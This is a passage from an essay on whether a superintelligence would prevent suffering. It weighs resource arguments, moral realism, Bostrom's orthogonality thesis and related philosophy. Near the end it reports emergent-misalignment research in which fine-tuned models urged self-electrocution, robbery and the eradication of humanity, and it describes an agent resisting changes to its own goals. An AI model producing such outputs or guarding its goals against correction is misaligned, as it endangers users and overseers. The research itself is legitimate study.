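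This is speculative. Nobody knows which kinds of software, if any, could suffer, and a machine might use a signal that served the same function as pain without hurting. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge this uncertainty and point out that the simpler a process can be and still suffer, the more likely an indifferent agent is to create huge numbers of such processes by accident.

Suppose energy is scarce, and a task takes 100 units of it with workers that suffer and 101 with workers that don't. An agent that cares only about saving energy will use the workers that suffer. If an engineer then finds a painless design that needs 99 units, the agent will switch to it. In both cases scarcity leads the agent to pick the design that uses less energy, so whether its workers suffer depends on the engineering.

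The writer Ben West, whose views Sotala and Gloor discuss, is hopeful that greater efficiency will reduce suffering. He describes people as generally "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they keep animals in factory farms because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Machines likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. But West admits that the pursuit of efficiency could also produce suffering, for example in simulated game worlds whose background characters can feel. In factory farming, efficiency made things worse for a very long time before any cheaper substitute appeared.

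The amount of suffering could be as large as that from wildlife. If none of the billion habitats went to nature, but each relied on workers whose suffering came to a thousandth of that in a wild habitat, the total would again equal that of a million wild Earths. This could happen even though the share given to nature, which the argument depended on, would be zero. For this suffering to outweigh the flourishing, the workers in each habitat would have to suffer more than everyone else there flourished, which is a demanding condition. So the limit on the proportion may well hold here too, but it would no longer depend on how much people like nature.

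Research could also cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations. If the simulated animals could feel, the simulation would reproduce wild-animal suffering. Tomasik expects that even a paperclip maximiser would want to do science and might experiment on minds that could suffer. A commenter on *Alice and Bob on big picture worldviews* predicts that a superintelligence with sole control of the world and no specific objection to suffering would create more of it than one planet holds, partly by simulating its ancestors. The commenter expects the total to be far below the theoretical maximum.

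Scarcity should limit such simulations somewhat. An agent that wanted to know how often intelligence evolves would have no reason to simulate the inner life of every beetle if a rough statistical model gave the same answer. The danger is in questions that can be answered only by simulating animals in enough detail for them to suffer. Even a small share of a superintelligence's resources could then cause a great deal of suffering. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that used 0.1 percent of the Sun's output for simulations would use about 2 million times the energy Earth receives from the Sun.

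Opportunity costs could also lead an agent to cause suffering it objects to, even though they were supposed to keep wild-animal suffering rare. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A superintelligence with classical utilitarian values that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffered, if designing painless ones would take longer. One day's delay would lose about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ potential lives, so the agent would accept that delay only to prevent an enormous amount of suffering.

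### Ethical views that give suffering priority

So far a unit of suffering has counted the same as a unit of flourishing. Suppose it counts k times as much. The future is then bad on balance if

s > F/(F + kN)

If F = 9N, the threshold is 90 percent when k is 1, about 47 percent when k is 10, and about 8 percent when k is 100. Once k reaches about 9,000, giving nature 0.1 percent is enough.

On some views, the threshold is zero. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. On that view, a single habitat where animals suffered that badly would be one too many, whatever the other 999,999,999 were like. Another common intuition is that it is good to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. Nearly everyone in a settled universe would be new, so most of the flourishing would not count as a benefit, but the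 suffering would still count as a harm.

Prioritarianism, the view that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, lowers the threshold less drastically. The size of the reduction depends on how much extra weight the view gives to the worst off.

The argument's third premise rules out an overwhelming asymmetry of this kind, so these views don't refute the argument, but people who hold them shouldn't find it reassuring. Tomasik estimates a chance of about 70 percent that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduced, leaving happiness out of the count. His main reason is that life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Capturing more of that energy would allow vastly more minds to exist, and total suffering would rise unless hardly any of them suffered.

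Tomasik's estimate and the resource argument can both be true, because a future can contain far more suffering than the present and still contain much more happiness than suffering. The disagreement is about whether the happiness makes up for the suffering, and further facts about land use or energy will not resolve it.

### Applying the wealth test and the values test

The wealth test is to imagine people with more resources but the same values and consider what would change. The result depends on how quickly they would run out of other uses for habitats. The table compares three invented civilisations that each like nature to some extent.

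| What people want | Nature's share of 1,000 habitats | Nature's share of 1 billion habitats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wild habitats, and as many others as possible | 10 (1%) | 10 (0.000001%) |
| Wild and other habitats in a fixed ratio of 1 to 999 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 million (0.1%) |
| 900 habitats for themselves, and wildlife in any left over | 100 (10%) | 999,999,100 (almost 100%) |

People who always have a use for another habitat keep wildlife rare however rich they become. If people want a fixed ratio, wildlife stays the same small proportion of the total, but its amount grows as fast as their wealth. The civilisation that needs only 900 habitats for itself starts with very little wildlife, but wildlife eventually fills almost all its habitats as it grows richer. With F = 9N, suffering outweighs flourishing once that civilisation has more than 9,000 habitats in total.

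Scarcity explains the absence of wildlife in that last civilisation while it has 900 habitats or fewer, because more resources would change what it did. But the protection fails there as wealth grows. In the first civilisation, the protection lasts because of its members' preferences. They always want more habitats for themselves and never want more than ten wild ones.

The reachable universe is finite, so resources would never be unlimited, but the argument depends on how they compare with people's wants. It is strongest if a superintelligence keeps finding valuable uses for each additional galaxy, and the earlier reasons for expecting large-scale expansion suggest that it might. It is weaker if human wants level off, as wants for food and floor space tend to, and a superintelligence that serves those wants has more galaxies than it needs.

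The values test keeps the billion habitats and changes what people want. If everyone shared Savage's enthusiasm for spreading life, they would face the same scarcity but fill most of the habitats with life. They would consider a planet of computers the poor use of resources. The resource argument therefore works only if people prefer their own flourishing to wild nature. Judging by how people use Earth's land, most probably do, although they have never had to decide what to do with a planet they didn't need.

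## The moral view: understanding suffering would lead to preventing it

A preference for cities and computers over forests protects animals only while people keep finding other uses for the land. A superintelligence that cared about suffering would protect them more dependably, because it would help even on planets that nobody else wanted. The case for expecting it to care has four steps:

1. A superintelligence would understand what suffering is like for those who suffer.
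2. Anyone who understood this would see that suffering is bad, whoever suffers, and that there is reason to prevent it.
3. Seeing this would move the superintelligence to prevent suffering, strongly enough to prevail over its other goals.
4. It would have the power to prevent a great deal of suffering at a cost it could bear.

Hardly anyone doubts step 4 for an agent that controls the output of a star. The dispute is over steps 1 to 3, which have to make the value the agent places on the relief (w in the earlier model) larger than what its main project would lose.

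Step 2 relies on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are no such facts, a superintelligence can't discover that suffering is bad in the way it might discover a new particle. Step 3 relies on motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalists deny this necessary link, so they think a person can sincerely judge that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. Step 1 is a claim about intelligence and doesn't depend on either view.

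Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that realism alone is not enough, because the moral truth must also be knowable and must compel action. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, about 65 percent accepted or leaned toward realism and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. At most about 41 percent can hold both views, and the share is probably well below that, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Only a minority of metaethicists therefore hold the combination of views the argument needs, though it is not an eccentric position.

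### Pain as something to know

Pearce treats the first three steps as one, because he thinks fully understanding pain includes being moved by it. *The Biointelligence Explosion* assumes that mental states are physical states. On that assumption, an animal's agony is as much a part of nature as the mass of an electron, and an agent unable to grasp it would be ignorant of a basic feature of the world. Pearce adds that the badness of agony is part of what agony is like. He thinks it hardly makes sense to say "I'm in agony, but the agony doesn't matter", and that anyone who thinks another creature's agony doesn't matter has not represented it adequately.

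A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first working out how to derive an "ought" from an "is". Pearce suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence might react the same way to all the suffering within its reach. He acknowledges that this needs a further premise, because a creature that minds its own pain may not mind anyone else's, and he gives Genghis Khan as an example of someone who did not seek everyone's happiness. Pearce's further premise is that a full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp every point of view impartially. He compares this to mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people who see someone else being touched feel the touch on their own body.

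Sociopaths seem to be a counterexample, because they know that their victims suffer but don't care. Pearce replies that understanding comes in degrees. A sociopath knows that the victim is in pain but does not represent the pain itself, which Pearce calls "an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the natural world". Ordinary people have the same defect in a milder form, because evolution favoured animals that treated their own point of view as the centre of things.

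This is a good reply about sociopaths, but understanding pain can also help someone be cruel. A torturer can cause more pain if he knows exactly what hurts. Pearce would say that the torturer still doesn't feel the pain as his own, which shows how much the argument depends on feeling pain rather than knowing about it. A surgeon who has had the same operation as her patient knows what it is like and can still cut without flinching. If understanding means only that kind of knowledge, a superintelligence could understand suffering without being moved to prevent it.

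If understanding suffering means actually feeling it, a superintelligence distressed by the suffering of wild animals could end its own distress by no longer representing the animals, which would be much easier than reforming nature. Pearce could answer that it would then no longer be a full-spectrum superintelligence. That is true by his definition, but it doesn't explain why an agent would remain one when it could stop representing the animals. It would need some motive to continue, and the argument can't assume that this motive is concern for the animals, because that concern is what it has to establish.

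Pearce also limits the argument to sentient minds. He doubts that a digital computer could ever be sentient, because he thinks it cannot bind its many separate operations into one experience. Such a machine might fill the universe with bliss or misery without understanding the difference. His conclusion therefore applies to enhanced biological minds, or to machines of some very different design, but not to the software that companies are now developing. He suspects that unfeeling software would be bad at predicting creatures who act on their feelings, but thinks it safest to stay agnostic about whether nonbiological robots could read other minds as well as humans do.

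Many philosophers think that software could feel, but a feeling machine might still not share others' feelings. Gordon Worley, commenting on Pearce's excerpt, objected that people understand others partly by using the same machinery they use to model themselves. A superintelligence might model other minds differently, as a meteorologist models a storm, and could then predict a scream accurately without the empathy that Pearce describes.

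### What an agent ought to do

Suppose a superintelligence does recognise that suffering is bad. The best-known argument about what follows is in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million.

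Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His weaker version requires us to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. A man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Neither version makes an exception for distance or for the presence of other people who could help, so a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to our help as the one in the pond.

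This principle is very demanding for most people. Singer concludes that, with the world as it is, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. It could be much less demanding for a superintelligence, which might have to give up only a tiny part of what it had. If the suffering of wild animals is bad, and the superintelligence knows how to relieve it without causing something comparably bad, the principle requires it to act.

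But under Singer's principle, whether an agent ought to prevent suffering depends on the moral importance of what it would give up, while whether it would do so depends on how much the agent itself values what it gives up. The digits that Bostrom's pi agent would sacrifice have almost no moral importance, so by Singer's principle it ought to provide relief, but it won't because it places no value on relief.

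Singer expects very few people to do everything they ought to do, since most are self-interested to some degree, but he denies that this counts against the duty. By the same reasoning, the duty's existence is not evidence that people will fulfill it. Someone who accepts his argument still needs step 3 to predict what a superintelligence will do.

### Whether better reasoning changes what an agent wants

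*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, gives a simple version of the contrast between followers of two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume's followers hold that beliefs have to fit the world, but that reason cannot criticise basic desires. Kant's followers hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, so the desires of rational beings should converge as they learn more. On Hume's view, learning facts can still change some desires. As a reader of the essay pointed out, someone who wants gin and learns that the glass contains gasoline will stop wanting to drink from it. But that person will still want gin, and on Hume's view no discovery about the glass could show that desire to be a mistake.

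The philosopher David Chalmers applied the contrast to superintelligence in 2010. If Hume is right, a system with any degree of intelligence and rationality could have any values, which is also what Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies. If Kant is right that a fully rational being is fully moral, and intelligence goes along with rationality, then an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers notes that intelligence might not bring the rationality Kant had in mind, which may be a special kind that already includes morality. He leans toward Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that if Kant is right, AI could be harder to control, because a machine that reasoned its way to better values might reject the ones its makers gave it.

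Some evidence from humans supports Kant's view. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The philosopher Peter Railton points to research finding cognitive deficits in psychopaths. He suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, it could be hard to build a highly intelligent machine without some moral sensitivity, or to remove that sensitivity later without damaging its other abilities.

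Comparing great scientists with mediocre ones provides weaker evidence than it seems to, because they are all human and have much the same capacity for shame, pity and friendship. The comparison shows at most what extra intelligence does in a creature that already has those feelings. Dung makes a more general reply to Railton and to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a superintelligence able to outreason people about everything would outreason them about ethics too. Dung accepts that it might write the best ethics papers in the world, but argues that it could still have no interest in acting on their conclusions.

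Dung's most useful point is that internalism doesn't rule this out, although it is supposed to. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, a person who knows all about morality but isn't moved by it. Strong internalists accept that such people can exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgements. On their view, amoralists use words like "ought" without quite meaning them, as an atheist might explain what believers hold sacred. This view allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. The internalist would only add that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement. So internalism secures step 3 but leaves step 2 in doubt, since the agent might know everything relevant about suffering and never make the kind of judgement that moves people.

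Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would meet either condition. The motivation that internalism implies may also be minimal. If a moral judgement always came with a slight motivation to relieve suffering, w would be greater than 0 but perhaps too small to make the agent act.

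Defenders of the moral view can also support step 3 by supposing that designers build the link between moral judgement and action into the machine. As *Meta-ethics and AI* observes, even an externalist can believe that an AI could commit itself to a course of action on the basis of its own moral judgements. Its designers might give it the goal of doing whatever is right and leave it to find out what that is. This could work, but the AI's good behaviour would then depend on the goal its designers chose as well as on its intelligence. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to kinder behaviour: cooperation might benefit the agent, benevolent dispositions might last, or the agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent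 AI unless someone deliberately designs for it.

### An agent that has to work out its own goal

Petersen starts from whatever goal the machine already has and argues that, if the goal is complex, working out what it means will lead the machine to take other people's goals seriously. His argument doesn't depend on there being moral facts or on moral judgements having a special power to motivate.

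Since the makers of the paperclip maximiser cannot settle in advance everything that counts as a paperclip, the machine has to learn its final goal. This raises a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. Learning requires a standard of success. If the standard is some further goal, then that was the final goal all along, and if there is no standard, any change to the goal is arbitrary. Yet when Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, most readers think he has learned something about what to value.

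Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard, meaning how well an agent's beliefs, plans and goals fit together when all of them are open to revision. Coherence also has to hold over time, which he illustrates with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense cares about pain in the normal way, except that she never minds pain on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Her plan conflicts with what she will want on the day, whereas a coherent agent has to make plans that its future selves will go along with.

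The boundary of the self is unclear for a program, which can copy itself, merge memories with another program or hand its project to a successor. Petersen thinks it would see no real difference between a future self that carried on its goal and a descendant that did. He extends this back to the people who gave the program its goal. A program told to make paperclips would ask why they wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals came from other people too. With no sharp line between itself and others, the program would end up seeking coherence among everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

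The argument is weakest where it moves from "no sharp line" to "no important difference". There is no sharp line between day and night, but noon and midnight are still very different. A machine could regard its own copies as fully itself, its designers as partly itself, and strangers as hardly itself at all. Learning what other people want would help it interpret its own goal, but would not give it a reason to adopt theirs. Animals are even more distant from the machine, and took no part in designing it. Although Petersen speaks of the goals of all creatures, a lion's goals conflict with a gazelle's, and both may conflict with those of people who want nature left as it is. Reconciling all these goals coherently might leave most predators in place.

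Petersen gives about a 30 percent chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His summary lists six claims that all have to be true. If each were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 82 percent to yield that figure, so all six can be quite plausible even though the conclusion is probably false. He acknowledges an objection from Allan Gibbard, who thinks a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering, and so he relies on the blurred boundaries between agents as well as on coherence. He also concedes that a machine with a simple goal, such as making as many objects as possible to one exact specification, might have nothing to learn and would be as dangerous as Bostrom fears.

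### What the true morality might require

Even a superintelligence that knew the moral truth and always acted on it would end suffering only if the moral truth required it. In Häggström's example, an AI might interpret "killing all humans has negative utility" as a statement about how many violations of the Ten Commandments the killing would involve, or about pleasure and suffering summed over all sentient beings. An agent devoted to the commandments would refrain from murder and theft, but the commandments contain nothing about parasites. Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals, so a machine that converged on his ethics might leave wild animals as they are.

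Oxford University Press's essay raises the possibility that superintelligences seeking knowledge might discover a cosmic purpose and abandon their earlier desires in order to serve it, and that this purpose might have nothing to do with us. The essay also argues that to look after people reliably, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and feelings, and would therefore have to be a rational agent. If Kant is right, that same rationality could one day lead it to conclude that humans don't matter.

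Pearce's superintelligence would give high priority to preventing suffering, but he doesn't promise that it would be good for humanity in its present form. He finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want meat-eating apes like us to exist. It might convert people into something happier. He also thinks classical utilitarianism may require turning all accessible matter into a substance optimised for bliss. An agent that did this would end suffering partly by replacing everything that could suffer.

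Defenders can reply that almost every serious moral theory counts agony as bad, so a superintelligence would need to get only this one point right. This agreement makes step 2 more plausible than it would be if suffering mattered only to utilitarians. But the theories differ over how much agony matters compared with liberty, the value of wild nature or the creation of happy lives, so an agent that agreed agony was bad might still rank other things above preventing it.

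### Whether people would converge on the right values

An aligned superintelligence would act on other people's values, so the moral view can also apply to the people in charge. With help from superintelligent advisers, they might come to see what is right and have their machines do it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this hope in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. A surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so.

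Convergence requires people who want to do what is best. Such a person might help the poor, but she would change course if she learned that something else would do more good, whereas someone who just wants to help the poor would carry on as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse see few people of the first sort. Most people like certain things, including their own power, and want more of them.

They accept that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human can. Many moral disagreements are really about facts, and good advisers could clear these up. Two people may disagree about euthanasia, for example, because they expect legalising it to have different effects. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. They may also reject advice that they find alien. For example, someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that after ages of ethical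 reflection they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and still buy the present.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take little reassurance from today's broad agreement on the value of health and wealth. These goods help with almost any goal, so people who want very different things can all favour them. Once technology can supply them in abundance, the differences will matter more. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move far apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. Past moral progress often came about because mistreated groups organised and protested. Chickens cannot do this, and people could design digital minds that never complained about servitude.

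Their main argument is that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may be very far from what people now want. If internalism is also true, anyone who learned the moral truth would feel some motivation to act on it, so people who preferred their present lives would have a reason not to learn it, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalism is true instead, everyone could learn the moral truth and carry on as before, like people who agree that they ought to give to charity but don't.

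If there are no moral facts, people's reflections can converge only on what they already share. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Ten open questions with four possible answers each allow about a million combinations. The hope that ideal reflection would lead everyone to the same combination depends on there being a single correct way to reflect, and people who doubt that there are moral facts have little reason to believe there is one.

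This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's concern, but a weaker one against expecting everyone to agree that agony is bad. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, while others think what matters is getting what one wants. The two groups could disagree about the ideal life and still both object to a fawn burning in a forest fire. The doubts about motivation still apply fully to suffering, because a person can agree that the fawn's pain is bad and do nothing about wildfires.

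MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent because of the arguments in the essay. Much of the improvement comes from the possibility of trade, which does not require everyone to converge on the same values. If most people wanted an ordinary kind of utopia and a minority were utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies that people can reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, people who cared about wild animals could offer something to owners who planned to fill a planet with wildlife, in exchange for not doing so. An owner who only mildly liked forests might accept a modest offer, but one who thought it a crime not to spread life would want far more and might refuse any offer.

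## The view that values decide but intelligence does not supply them

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could understand suffering without wanting to prevent it, contrary to the moral view. The value it places on relieving suffering (w in the earlier model) could then be large, zero or negative, however intelligent it is.

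Bostrom adds some caveats. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal that plays no part in an agent's decisions may not count as the agent's goal, so having a goal may take some intelligence. And a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long. These caveats give little support to the moral view, because indifference to suffering is neither complicated nor self-defeating. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

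He also warns against judging the range of possible minds by the people we know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical compared with how different minds could be. Even an alien species would probably care about food, injury and its young because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of them.

### If beliefs can motivate

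Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire, a view that would support the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and gives three ways this might happen.

Even if believing that suffering is bad always produces some desire to prevent it, an agent might not act on that desire or might never have it. It might have a stronger desire that overrides this one. It might be extremely intelligent and never form the belief. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, only a process that finds whatever actions lead to more paperclips. The first of these replies is the least secure, because it leaves the agent with a slight wish to help, which it might act on if it had enough resources.

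Some philosophers would say that an agent with no concern for suffering is irrational, however clever it is. Bostrom answers with Parfit's original version of the Hortense story, in which a man would rather suffer greatly on a future Tuesday than feel the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at predicting, planning and getting what he wants.

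Petersen objected that Hortense's plans conflict with what she will want when Tuesday comes. An agent that has never cared about anyone else's pain has no such conflict. A paperclip maximiser wants paperclips every day, so its future selves will approve of the plans it makes today.

Bostrom treats moral facts in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully comprehends them will act on them, an agent might lack the faculty needed to comprehend them fully. Similarly, a chemist with no sense of smell can know everything about the molecules in a perfume without knowing how it smells. The moral view holds only if the faculty for fully comprehending moral facts is part of what makes an agent good at planning, and the existence of moral facts would not show that it is.

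### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. No agent could become highly intelligent and stay that way if its goal was to be much less efficient. Nor could an agent function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. He sets such cases aside and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible goals extremely little.

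Armstrong argues mainly by working out what someone who denies this has to believe. If high intelligence ruled out some goal G, no efficient agent with that goal could exist. A human society that spent a million years trying to build one would fail, no pattern of rewards could train one, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. A well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so either, because it would itself be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last consequence contradicts everything we know about human nature.

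Human societies have pursued terrible goals efficiently, but they were not superintelligent, and a defender of the moral view can say they would have stopped if they had understood more. Armstrong also imagines a being with unlimited intelligence and goal G that designs a machine to pursue G. Here he assumes the point in dispute, because defenders of the moral view deny that such a being would keep a cruel or indifferent goal.

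His better evidence is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI works out which actions will bring the most reward, whatever the reward is for, and nothing in the definition lets a discovery about ethics change what earns a reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but computable approximations exist. Anyone who thinks intelligence must make an agent kind has to explain why it wouldn't make AIXI kind, or deny that AIXI is intelligent in the relevant sense.

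Armstrong also points to how much humans vary. Scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and include Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics who became an ardent Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's germ-warfare experiments on prisoners. People like Lenard show that great scientific ability can coexist with terrible values, even if they are as rare among great scientists as Aaronson suggests. Armstrong thinks that if we could build human-level AI, we could give it any goal that some human has had, and then use rewards to make that goal more extreme.

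### Arguments that agents must be moral

The computer scientist András Kornai argues against orthogonality by building on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Gewirth reasons that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to do so, and must therefore regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Since an agent's only basis for the claim is that it is an agent, it has to grant every other agent the same right or contradict itself. If this is correct, a superintelligence could violate others' rights only by being illogical.

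The weak step in Gewirth's argument is the move from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her king to be safe, but she doesn't contradict herself by attacking her opponent's. A superintelligence could likewise protect its own freedom without claiming that anyone owed it anything. Because Gewirth's principle protects agents, it's also unclear how much it would protect a fish, which can perhaps suffer but does little that resembles acting for a purpose.

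Mark Waser argued in 2008 that certain moral systems are attractors: any AI that starts under some mild constraints will drift toward them, though an AI without those constraints might not. Bostrom gives a reason to expect an AI to resist such drift. If the pi agent foresaw that it would become compassionate, it would expect to compute fewer digits, so it would try to prevent the change. An agent might still accept a change to its goals if it already wanted to become compassionate, or if adopting the goal of keeping its promises would lead others to trust it. In both cases the change depends on what the agent wanted before or whom it needed to please. Even if agents have no rational duty to keep their goals, as Ward and her co-authors argue, nothing would make them drift toward kindness in particular.

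A more serious difficulty is that we can learn little about which agents are likely from a claim about which are possible. One professional basketball player was only 160 centimetres tall, but height still helps. Intelligence could likewise make concern for suffering much more common without guaranteeing it. Armstrong accepts that a particular team using particular methods will build the first advanced AIs, and he sees the thesis mainly as a warning to that team not to rely on intelligence to give the AIs good goals.

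Bostrom suggests predicting a system's values from what its designers intended and were competent to achieve, or from what it inherited if they copied it from a human mind. In 2012 he thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count sand than one with human-like values. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they acquire human ideas about kindness and cruelty whether or not anyone programs those ideas in. Experiments on these models can show whether their values change when their abilities don't, and whether they improve as the models become more capable.

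### Changing a model's values but not its abilities

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on thousands of programming requests paired with code with security flaws. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

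Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Jeremiah Giordani notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that it did not arise from training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Its rate also varied with the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but 6 percent were on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

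Bad advice can have the same effect as bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the standard one, so the fine-tuning probably did more than remove a learned habit of refusing.

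Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity into patterns that each roughly correspond to a concept. One pattern was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code had caused.

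This is close to the values test described earlier, because the same network, with nearly the same knowledge, behaves decently or maliciously depending on how strongly one internal pattern is active. A model that talks like a villain may only be playing a part, and may not want anything at all. But if a powerful agent acts out the part, the difference matters little for predicting what it would do.

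Domingues and colleagues checked whether ability really stays the same. They fine-tuned eight models, whose internal parameters are public, on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humanity, with 3,202 test items, and left out any items on the same subject as the training data. If r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did so afterwards, the shift is

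(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, a model that goes from misbehaving 10 percent of the time to 37 percent has a shift of 0.3. The researchers measured ability with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
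|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In six of the eight models, ability changed by less than two points. Qwen3-32B improved slightly while its behaviour got worse. But the models' abilities were not completely intact, because most of them gave many more incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded before measuring misbehaviour. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost competence rather than changed values. The eight behaviours include hallucination, which can result from ignorance as easily as from bad values. Hostility to humanity is harder to explain by ignorance, and it shifted by an average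 of 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B.

Schreiber and Goldstein separated skill from misalignment by saving copies of their models during training. When insecure code eventually caused misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point produced a model that was nearly as skilled and still behaved well outside that task.

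These experiments show that a model can keep most of its ability while its values, or at least the values it acts on, get much worse. This fits the orthogonality view and is a problem for any version of the moral view that says today's level of understanding is enough to ensure good behaviour. Pearce could reply that these models don't understand suffering at all, since he doubts that digital computers can feel.

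### Whether more capable models have better values

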